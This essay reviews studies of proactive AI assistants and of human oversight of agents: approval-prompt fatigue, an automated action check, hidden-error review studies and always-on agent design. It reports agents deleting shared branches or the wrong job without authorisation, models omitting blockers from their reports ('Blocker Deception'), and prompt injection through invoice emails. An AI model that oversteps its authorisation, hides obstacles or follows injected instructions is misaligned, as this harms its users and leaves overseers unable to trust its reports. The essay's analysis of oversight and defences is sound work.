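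The real developers spent much more of their time looking around than the simulated ones did. Selecting text or moving the cursor made up about 40% of their recorded operations, and switching between views another 13%. They worked in quick bursts separated by pauses of tens of seconds, opened irrelevant files and undid their own edits. The simulated developers mostly edited and navigated directly towards the goal, with about a second between operations.

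The researchers then asked models to work out from the real recordings what each developer was trying to do. The best model working from the recording alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 13.57% of the time. Agents that could also search the project's code did better, and the best, built on GPT-5.4, was right 35.57% of the time. But these agents averaged 23 tool calls per guess. Newer models may do better.

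Li and colleagues suggest that simulated benchmarks overestimate how well assistants read people's intentions. Scores on their benchmark are far below those on Lu and colleagues' benchmark, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues' test counts only suggestions that match what the developer actually intended, although a developer might also accept a helpful suggestion for something else. It also includes only moments when the developer had a definite goal, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant would interrupt for no reason.

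The training results are cleaner evidence of a gap. One small model guessed correctly 2.53% of the time before training. Training on simulated recordings lowered that to 1.97%, while training on real ones raised it to 5.84%. Training on simulated recordings and then real ones worked best, at 7.63%. Two other models showed the same pattern.

Writing a request takes time, but it lets a person tell the agent what they want, which even the best agent in this study failed to work out nearly two-thirds of the time. If an assistant acts on its own guess to save developers the typing, they could easily spend more time correcting it than they would have spent writing the request.

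### Deciding when to act

Using a large language model to monitor someone's work all day is slow and expensive, because the model has to process the recent history even when it makes no suggestion. Liu and colleagues instead used a small model that represents events, files and web pages as a network. For each new event, the small model estimates whether the user needs help and picks out the relevant files or pages. A language model runs only if the user seems to need help, and then writes the suggestion.

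The small model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Given one moment that required help and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model tested in that role. So deciding whether to step in doesn't seem to require a large model, though neither score is very good.

Adding the small model raised the F1 scores of 14 language models by 16.7 points on average. Little of this came from better timing. The average fell by only 3.2 points when the researchers had the language model write a suggestion at every event, but by 8.6 when they replaced the files and pages the small model had selected with random ones. They used Lu and colleagues' benchmark, which barely lowers an agent's score for making too many suggestions, so good timing might matter more elsewhere.

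For oversight, the most useful part of this design is that it separates watching from acting. The program that watches all day can be built without the ability to send email or pay bills. It can also run on the owner's computer, although anything it passes to an outside language model still leaves that computer.

### Preparing while the user is away

An assistant can also use the time between requests to prepare for the next one. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAct, a system that predicts what the user will want to know and looks up the answers that seem most valuable. For example, someone who has just asked how much their employer adds to their pension will probably want to know how to enrol. ProAct then sends the result, keeps it for a later reply or stores it silently.

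The researchers compared ProAct with an assistant that only answered and with one that searched between messages without predicting anything. Each assistant held 200 conversations with simulated users.

| Average per conversation | Only answers | Searches without predicting | Predicts and prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until essential needs were met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
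| Share of claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra text processed, in tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

With ProAct, users asked about one fewer question per conversation, a reduction of 11.7%, and conversations were 14.8% shorter. This is one of the few direct measurements of the effort of asking. However, the researchers designed the conversations so that some needs followed predictably from others, while real users change the subject more freely. A language model also judged the answers.

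It is also unclear how much of the reduction in turns came from anticipation. A comparison assistant, adapted from Lu and colleagues' method, anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, against 703 for ProAct. Yet it met the essential needs in 7.15 turns, a reduction about four-fifths as large as ProAct's. The comparison is rough because this assistant had a different prompt and access to the full set of facts, but a response-only agent may be able to achieve much of the benefit by volunteering more information in each reply.

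Work prepared in advance may also be welcome when an immediate offer isn't. Oh and colleagues gave 30 people imagined scenarios in which an assistant did something useful without being asked. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with what the person was doing. When the assistant worked during an inactive period such as the night, 97.8% accepted, even though the result needed correcting the next morning. Most participants still preferred later help when the immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and didn't interrupt anything. They did not have to correct any real work, and might have been less enthusiastic if they had. But the answers suggest that people often lose nothing by getting help a few hours later.

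### A delay of about a second

*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) examines much shorter delays. Nine developers used an assistant in their daily work for about two months, during which it changed how it timed its suggestions. Better timing raised the developers' acceptance of code suggestions from 4.9% to 18.6%. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) cite this result in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*.

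| When suggestions appeared | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 267 | 4.9% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 189 | 15.4% |
| After a pause that adapted to the developer | 1,032 | 192 | 18.6% |

Just waiting for a pause in typing produced about three-quarters of the improvement. The further gain from adapting the pause is less certain because the analysis treated each suggestion as independent, even though they all went to the same few developers. The developers also used the three versions one after another, so their habits may have changed.

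A higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the developers got more help. They accepted fewer suggestions in total in each of the later phases, although the phases differed in length and we can't compare them day by day. Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a poor suggestion and fix it later, or reject a good one because of its style. The assistant generated far fewer useless suggestions, which reduced computing costs and probably irritated developers less.

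All three versions offered suggestions without being asked. The study therefore supports pausing briefly before an unprompted suggestion, but it does not measure what users lose when an assistant only responds to requests.

### If the agent may only suggest or prepare

Most of the gains so far came from assistants that only offered text or information. ProAct looked things up, and the coding assistants proposed code that developers could ignore. Assistants could still deliver these gains under a rule against unprompted action, but not under a rule against all initiative.

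Pei and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Among the well-timed responses that annotators rejected, 312 carried out an action, and 238 of those went too far. In 178 of those 238 cases (about 75%), annotators accepted another model's reminder or preparation at the same moment, so an acceptable milder step was usually available in these cases. These figures don't measure how often a reminder could have replaced an action that annotators accepted.

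Reminders tended to fail in the opposite way, by offering too little help. This was true of 329 of the 623 reminders that were well timed but rejected. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had read relevant files or records, and 40.8% of those from models that had not. The gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when the researchers compared responses at the same moments and adjusted for differences between models. A grade 2 assistant, which may message its owner but not investigate first, would probably give worse warnings than a grade 3 assistant.

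Models could also act acceptably when they followed narrow instructions. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

Acting unasked should still have an advantage when nobody is there to read a reminder. If the workshop owner is on holiday without her phone, a payment the assistant only drafted will go overdue, as it would if the assistant had never noticed it. Acting also saves her time spent on approvals, and studies of approval prompts give some idea of how valuable that can be. In the earlier invented figures, she lost little when a rule stopped the assistant from paying unprompted, and far more when the rule also stopped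 it from asking whether to pay. The benchmark results are consistent with this, but no experiment here measures the actual loss from either restriction.

### Promised and measured benefits

Companies already use initiative as a selling point for agents. Google, for example, has advertised its coding agent Jules as "a proactive AI partner". Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, compared the public documentation of five coding products, including Jules. They found plenty of schedules and event triggers, but no product that documented weighing the cost of an interruption or deliberately choosing to stay silent. They propose a more discerning agent but report no measured results for it.

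The best evidence of a benefit to real people comes from short user studies. Li and colleagues report that proactive coding assistants improved task performance by 12 to 18% on average in earlier work. But participants in such studies are given a set task, so the studies can measure time saved on that task but reveal little about the needs people would overlook in an ordinary month.

None of these studies followed people using a response-only assistant in their normal work to measure how many bills they paid late, how many problems they missed or how long they spent writing requests. Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest a method they call shadow mode, which could fill part of this gap. The agent watches and records what it would have said, but shows the user nothing. Reviewers later judge each decision using only the information available when the agent made it.

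In the workshop, such a program could run for a few months beside an assistant that waits. The owner could then compare the program's unsent warnings with her late payments and disputed invoices, and count how many warnings would have been false alarms. Reviewers would also have to check some of the moments when the program recorded nothing, or the comparison would leave out every problem that both she and the program had missed.

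## How well people check agents that wait for approval

An owner who lets her assistant act only when asked loses some help but is supposed to gain better oversight, because a person starts each run and can refuse each risky step. The power to refuse protects her only if she recognises a bad action when the assistant proposes it. Several recent studies looked at how often people recognise one. Most of the participants were programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily and whose work is comparatively easy to mark as right or wrong.

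### One dangerous command

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can run commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask for approval first. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

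Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a language model that can block an action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the tester and the check could each have vetoed the command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check stopped alone.

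Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who approve prompts without reading them may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the late group may have been careless from the start. Even early on, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue could explain only part of the failure.

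In the timber invoice example, asking was worthwhile only if the owner caught more than one bad payment in seven, so the difference between 17% and 5% matters. If she catches 17%, she is just above that threshold, and asking is best when the assistant puts the chance that she wants the payment between about 66% and 70%. If she catches 5%, she is far below it, and asking is not worthwhile.

The experiment measured judging and stopping in a test environment, not on the testers' own projects, and people may approve a deletion there that they would refuse at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. It also did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment,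 and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular workplace, but the true figure would have to be much higher to show that approval prompts work well.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read them, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% if one request in a thousand were dangerous. It is worrying only when combined with the experiment, which suggests that people also accept most of the dangerous requests.

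Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command that starts Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. An agent that asks permission by default can therefore hardly ever ask in practice.

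This is understandable, because answering prompts takes time. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Some of that gap may be because more productive teams adopted the check first, and pull requests are a rough measure of useful work.

People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives while the person is still thinking about what they want. But someone may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so we don't know how many bad ones people approved.

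Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model scored the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Based on those scores, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Deleting rows from a live database would count as serious on this scale.

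This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. People chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatically checked ones. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatically checked ones, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode, so the overall rates of harm can't be compared.

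### Leaving the check to software

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated check works. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip it, as do edits inside the project folder. For other actions, a quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-checks whatever the first one flagged. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it should block. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

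In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Cursor, a company with a competing programming tool, says its own similar check blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. People using either product have far fewer decisions to make, and those decisions are more likely to need their attention.

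The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It let through 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In one example from Anthropic's internal records of such behaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent also tried to delete the copies on a shared server. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Both users had requested the run but had not authorised the deletions the agents attempted.

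In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A person should do better here, because whoever wrote the request knows what it meant. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes use that knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that the check is "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The later experiment suggests that few users review that carefully. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

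An automated check like this can reduce harm without making people better at noticing or judging what an agent does. Like the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, it can also work regardless of who or what started the run. When no one is there to ask, Claude Code ends the run after repeated blocks.

### Checking without finding the mistake

Someone who approves a dangerous command in a second or two may not have read it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had time to check and mostly did.

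Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In another two it made an error that caused an automatic test to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it made an error that the test didn't catch. Participants had to pass the test before handing in their work, but they were warned in the instructions that it covered only basic functions.

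Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or trying out examples. Effective oversight is whether they find the error and fix it. In 71 tasks with a hidden error and a usable result, participants fixed 28, or 39%. The researchers traced where the checking broke down:

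| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| The participant recognised the error | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted test. The largest drop is from participants who checked at all to those who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Many participants never tried anything that specific, and some just asked the agent to check its own code.

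Participants were no better at telling when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error in place. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves highly weren't more thorough than everyone else. Product developers will therefore learn little by asking users whether they feel confident in their review, but they might learn more by asking whether users checked more or less than usual.

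Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, which is consistent with reading and thinking. If so, counting clicks and tests would be a misleading way for a supervisor to judge oversight.

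In this small group, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An agent lets beginners produce work they couldn't have produced alone, which is the work they are least able to check. The workshop owner is in the same position if she asks her assistant for a tax calculation she doesn't know how to do herself.

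The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, participants saw how their earlier solutions had done against the full requirements. This suggests that people check better after learning what they missed, though one participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results. People who approve an agent's work in an office seldom get such feedback, or get it months later.

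Seeing an agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the result justifies further study but not a firm conclusion. If the effect is real, people overseeing an agent that is nearly always right will mostly not be looking for errors, as happened with the reliable route planner in the drone experiments.

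The 39% also depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The errors, the people and the time available were all different in Anthropic's experiment, so the gap between its 13.6% and this 39% isn't evidence that people are three times better at reviewing finished work.

### Settings, plans and glances

In these experiments, the researchers chose when people checked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents in their own work. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as do the paper's three researchers.

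The developers did much of their oversight before the agent did anything. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone. Many then worked out a plan with the agent, asked it to justify its choices, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. One developer wrote the central lines of code and had the agent fill in the rest. The developers did this partly to have less to review and repair later.

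Participants in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent while it worked, and usually just glanced at its log when they did. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Intervening halfway also had limited value. One developer said that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when given better information, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A stop button works in such a case, but the user loses the work done so far.

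Most of what developers described as checking came afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask how the code worked. But reviewing code that someone else wrote is slow, and developers felt they had to read it all again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. So they took shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, on the assumption that it had followed the plan.
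- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in the programming language Go after about a month's acquaintance with it, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when people have too much to read, not as laziness. They may be right, but the interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. *Looks Fine to Me* gives some idea, because every hidden error in it passed the required test. Judging an agent by its plan has a similar weakness. Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected, and a plan lists only the agent's expected actions.

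Some of this early work would carry over to an agent that starts by itself. A list of forbidden deletions still applies when nobody is present, as long as the software enforces it. But planning together requires a person who is there at the start and knows what they want from this particular run. Making an agent wait for a request therefore has an advantage, though only for people who use the opportunity to plan.

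### Interrupting the agent, and being asked

Developers' habits have probably changed since those interviews, as agents have taken on longer tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how supervision changes with experience. New Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

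Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that account, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and longer turns leave more time for an interruption. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from people who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. The data show that people do stop the agent, but not how many harmful actions they stopped in time or how many they missed.

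The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In Anthropic's sample, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

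By asking these questions, the agent takes the initiative with its overseer during a run that somebody requested. Anthropic draws cautious conclusions from them. The agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and a planning feature in the product may prompt some of them. A language model also sorted the reasons, because Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions.

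Anthropic argues from these results that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the evidence about approval prompts supports its case against requiring approval for every action. Supporting the proposed alternative would take evidence that people who can intervene do so when it matters, which counts of interruptions can't provide.

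### An agent that pauses for a choice

The best evidence that an agent's questions help comes from *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study with blind and low-vision people. Software that operates websites could be particularly useful to them, but they can't easily watch what it does on the screen.

In a one-week field study, four people gave 638 requests to an existing agent called TaxyAI. It reported completing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 113 others it had made a plain mistake, such as picking the "cheapest" product without sorting by price. In the remaining 182 it had made a choice that the user should have made. Some of these requests left out necessary details, such as the date of a flight. Others could be met in several ways. For example, when one person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose among equally cheap flavours. Interviews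 suggested that people almost never realised there had been a choice.

These people had started every run, knew what it was for and received a report at the end. They still couldn't object to a decision because they didn't know the agent had made one. Sighted people would have an easier time, but only if they were looking at the screen. An approval prompt for "add this item to the basket" wouldn't show them the other flavours either.

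Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that tries to notice such choices and pause. At each step, it writes and answers questions about the request and the page, such as whether more than one item fits. If any answer is yes, it gathers the details the user would need, stops, and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. Ten other blind and low-vision people tried it alongside TaxyAI and Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI.

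| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |

Participants completed more tasks with Morae and got more of what they wanted, but they took longer. They also rated their control over the choices higher, which is consistent with a measured result. However, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of pausing, because Morae also played sounds as it worked and confirmed when it had finished, while Operator streamed images of a remote browser that a screen reader couldn't read.

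Recognising when to pause proved difficult. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and it paused at about 70% of the points where it should have. On tasks that needed no pause, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator, partly because it paused unnecessarily. A simpler version that was only told to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear did so at just 19% of the right points. These systems used a model from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Still, an instruction in the settings such as "ask me if you're unsure" may be much less effective than the person who wrote it expects.

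If two in five of an assistant's questions are pointless, its owner may also start answering all of them without thinking, as people seem to do with approval prompts. A two-hour session won't reveal this. One participant in the Morae trial was happy for the agent to go ahead by itself and asked for a setting to let each person choose how often it pauses. Another wanted to know the agent's level of confidence in its suggestions. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary each pause is, so that the agent would be more likely to pause before making a payment than before scrolling down a page.

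### Obstacles that go unmentioned

An agent can also leave a problem out of its report instead of asking about it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as an earlier one, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

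The two results went in opposite directions, which is awkward for oversight because a model's actions can improve while its reports become less reliable. Suppose the workshop owner asks her assistant to reconcile March's payments with the bank statement, but the statement is missing from the folder. If the assistant uses only the invoices and tells her that March is done, she has no reason to look further. She may even be less suspicious of the result than of a report she hadn't requested, because she asked for the work herself.

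The software that runs the assistant's tools could also show her, beside the summary, a list of every file it failed to open and every call that returned an error. She could check the summary against this list, though it would miss obstacles that produced no error, such as a statement with a page missing. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied had no such check when they relied on the agent's own summary of its changes.

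### Steps, plans and questions

The evidence against approving single steps is the strongest of these findings because it comes from a large experiment that counted errors caught. It applies to long series of prompts in which nearly every request is harmless. Someone who sees three payment requests a week, each for a noticeable sum, may do much better than a tester on their fiftieth command. The evidence supports reserving approval for a few important actions and using software to screen the rest.

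Approving a plan looks more promising, but so far the evidence shows only that people engage with plans, not how often they notice a bad one or how often the agent then does something that wasn't in the plan. Designers can prevent some of these unplanned actions by having the software enforce the plan. If the owner approves payments to three named suppliers for a total of €4,000, the payment tool can refuse a fourth supplier or a larger sum without asking her.

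Of the three arrangements, only having the agent ask questions led to measurably better outcomes for users, and that result comes from a trial with ten people. The questions in that trial were about preferences, which users can answer without special knowledge. If an agent asks someone whether to overwrite a database they don't understand, the question can draw their attention to the decision, but they may be no better able to make it than the testers who approved dangerous commands.

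The experiments and trials all used work that a person had requested, and the usage data on interruptions come from interactive sessions, so none of this evidence tests whether people oversee an agent better or worse when it starts by itself. It does show that a person can start a run and approve its steps without overseeing it. An owner who finds six prepared payments on her screen in the morning might check them less carefully because she hasn't just been thinking about them, or more carefully because she is looking at six payments together instead of the fifty-first prompt of the afternoon.

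Anthropic's method could test this with one change. Half the testers would start the agent themselves, and the other half would review prompts from an agent started by a timer. Both groups would have the same tasks, number of prompts and dangerous command. If one group caught 13.6% of the commands and the other caught 8%, an experiment with about 1,050 people in total would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

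## How always-on agents start their own work

An agent that runs on a timer can use almost the same software as one that waits for a person. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that always-on agents use the same loop of model and tools as other agents. They differ in the parts around the loop, which control when the agent starts, what it keeps between runs and how its work reaches the user. Developers can add these parts one at a time, and each can look like a small convenience. Together they can turn an agent that only responds into one that picks its own tasks, even if nobody decides to drop the rule against initiating work.

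### An agent that sleeps between runs

Always-on agents are inactive most of the time. When an event arrives, the software opens a session (a transcript of messages and tool calls). The agent does its work, saves information about what happened, and becomes inactive again until the next event. *Long-running agents*, developer documentation from the hosting company Cloudflare, describes such agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes".

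Anthropic lists five parts around the loop. In the joinery workshop they might work like this:

- The event inbox stores things that have happened, such as the arrival of the timber supplier's email.
- Timers create an event at a set time, such as eight on Wednesday morning.
- Memory keeps what the assistant will need in later runs, such as the fact that this supplier often sends the same invoice twice.
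- Permissions limit what the assistant may do, for example by letting it draft a transfer but not submit it.
- The outbox holds messages on their way to the owner, such as a note that €1,840 falls due on Friday.

With an inbox, each source of events adds its event to a database table, and a background program called a worker reads from the table. Letting every source call the agent directly would be simpler, but Anthropic warns that two events arriving together could then start competing runs, and that a crash could lose an event. For example, the supplier's email and the Wednesday timer might each start a run that pays the same bill. If the worker takes events from the inbox one at a time, the second run can detect that the first has already paid.

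The inbox could also help the owner keep track of the assistant, because it lists everything that has triggered it. But her own messages, automatic reminders and emails from strangers all go into the same table. The software treats them all alike unless the developer records each event's source and bases permissions on it.

Every run in this design begins with an event, so a company could truthfully say that an always-on agent only responds. Dias Ferreira's definition would support that claim, because it counts scheduled and event-driven work as reactive. A response-only rule therefore has to specify whose events an agent may respond to.

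Stopping the agent also becomes more complicated. While it sleeps, an ordinary stop button has no run to interrupt. Restarting the system may not help either, since Cloudflare tells developers that stored schedules survive restarts, although timers held only in working memory do not. In a system with Anthropic's five parts, the owner could stop different things with different results:

| What the owner does | What can still happen |
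|---|---|
| Stops the current run | A timer or a waiting event starts another run |
| Cancels every timer | Incoming emails still wake the assistant |
| Pauses the worker | Messages already in the outbox may still go out |
| Withdraws permission to pay | The assistant still runs, reads and writes messages |

Pausing an always-on assistant may only postpone its work, because events stay in its inbox. If the owner pauses it during a two-week holiday, it may process two weeks of emails when it resumes and act on reminders for bills she has since paid. A pause button would be safer if it let her review or discard the backlog before the assistant resumed.

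### One request, many runs

The workshop's assistant can go from response-only to choosing its own work in four changes. The table shows what the owner still decides after each change.

| Change | What starts a run | What the owner has decided |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | The clock | The task and the time |
| An event trigger | Somebody else's email | The task and the kind of email |
| Timers that the assistant sets | An earlier run | The task |
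| A stored goal | Any of these | The aim |

At first, the owner types "pay any supplier bills due by Friday" each Wednesday. When she tires of typing it, she schedules it to run every Wednesday at eight o'clock. The assistant does the same work as before, but one decision now leads to 52 runs a year. If she had it check every 15 minutes instead, one decision would lead to 35,040 runs a year.

Several products gained the ability to run agents on a schedule in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) describes agents that a team can share and schedule, including one that compiles a metrics report every Friday. Anthropic added scheduled runs to its Managed Agents service on 9 June, according to Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026). On 9 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can also run on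 a schedule.

A scheduled assistant still responds to its owner, but to what she wanted when she set it up. Suppose 3% of standing instructions go out of date each month because a supplier changes or a budget runs out. After a year, about 31% would be out of date. If the software cancelled each instruction after three months unless the owner renewed it, and she always spotted the outdated ones, the share would never go much above 9%. An expiry date would therefore give her some of the benefit of a fresh request without making her type it every week. But she might renew everything without reading it, as many people do with approval prompts.

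A user also needs a way to find her old instructions. In June, ChatGPT gained a page for scheduled tasks, which gives users one place to look. In *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, Bonifacic (2026) admitted never having thought to ask the chatbot to do something later.

### When a stranger's email starts the work

Next, the owner tells the assistant to deal with invoices as they arrive. If the timber supplier's billing system sends one at three on Sunday morning, the assistant starts work on it then.

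The owner authorised the assistant to handle incoming email, but the sender decides when it runs and supplies much of the text it reads. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can start a run. A response-only assistant would also read a forged invoice if the owner asked it to go through the inbox, so waiting for a request doesn't protect her from forgery. But an event trigger lets the forger choose an hour when nobody is watching, and try again without waiting for her to ask the assistant to check the inbox.

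Event triggers are common in programming. HatchWorks, a consultancy, describes Routines, a Claude Code feature that can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or after an event on the code-sharing site GitHub. For example, when a programmer proposes a change, Claude can review it before a human reviewer sees it. This seems a sensible use, because a review doesn't alter the code and a person still reads the change.

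It can be hard to say whom an event-driven agent is responding to. A product team at OpenAI built one that answers employees' questions in Slack, a workplace chat service, and files a ticket when it finds a new issue. OpenAI calls its answers proactive. From the team's point of view, the agent is following a standing instruction, but an employee who asked a colleague a question gets an answer from an agent they never addressed. Another of OpenAI's agents watches public forums and turns feedback into tickets, so a stranger's complaint can create work inside the company.

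An extra ticket does little harm, but an email that can trigger a payment needs more care. The assistant should treat "please pay €1,840" in an email as a claim by the sender, not as an order. Language models sometimes confuse the two, and attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. OpenAI says it has built safeguards against this into its workspace agents. Software can also restrict what a run started by an outsider's email may do, and those restrictions apply even if the model mistakes the email's contents for orders.

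### An agent that sets its own alarm

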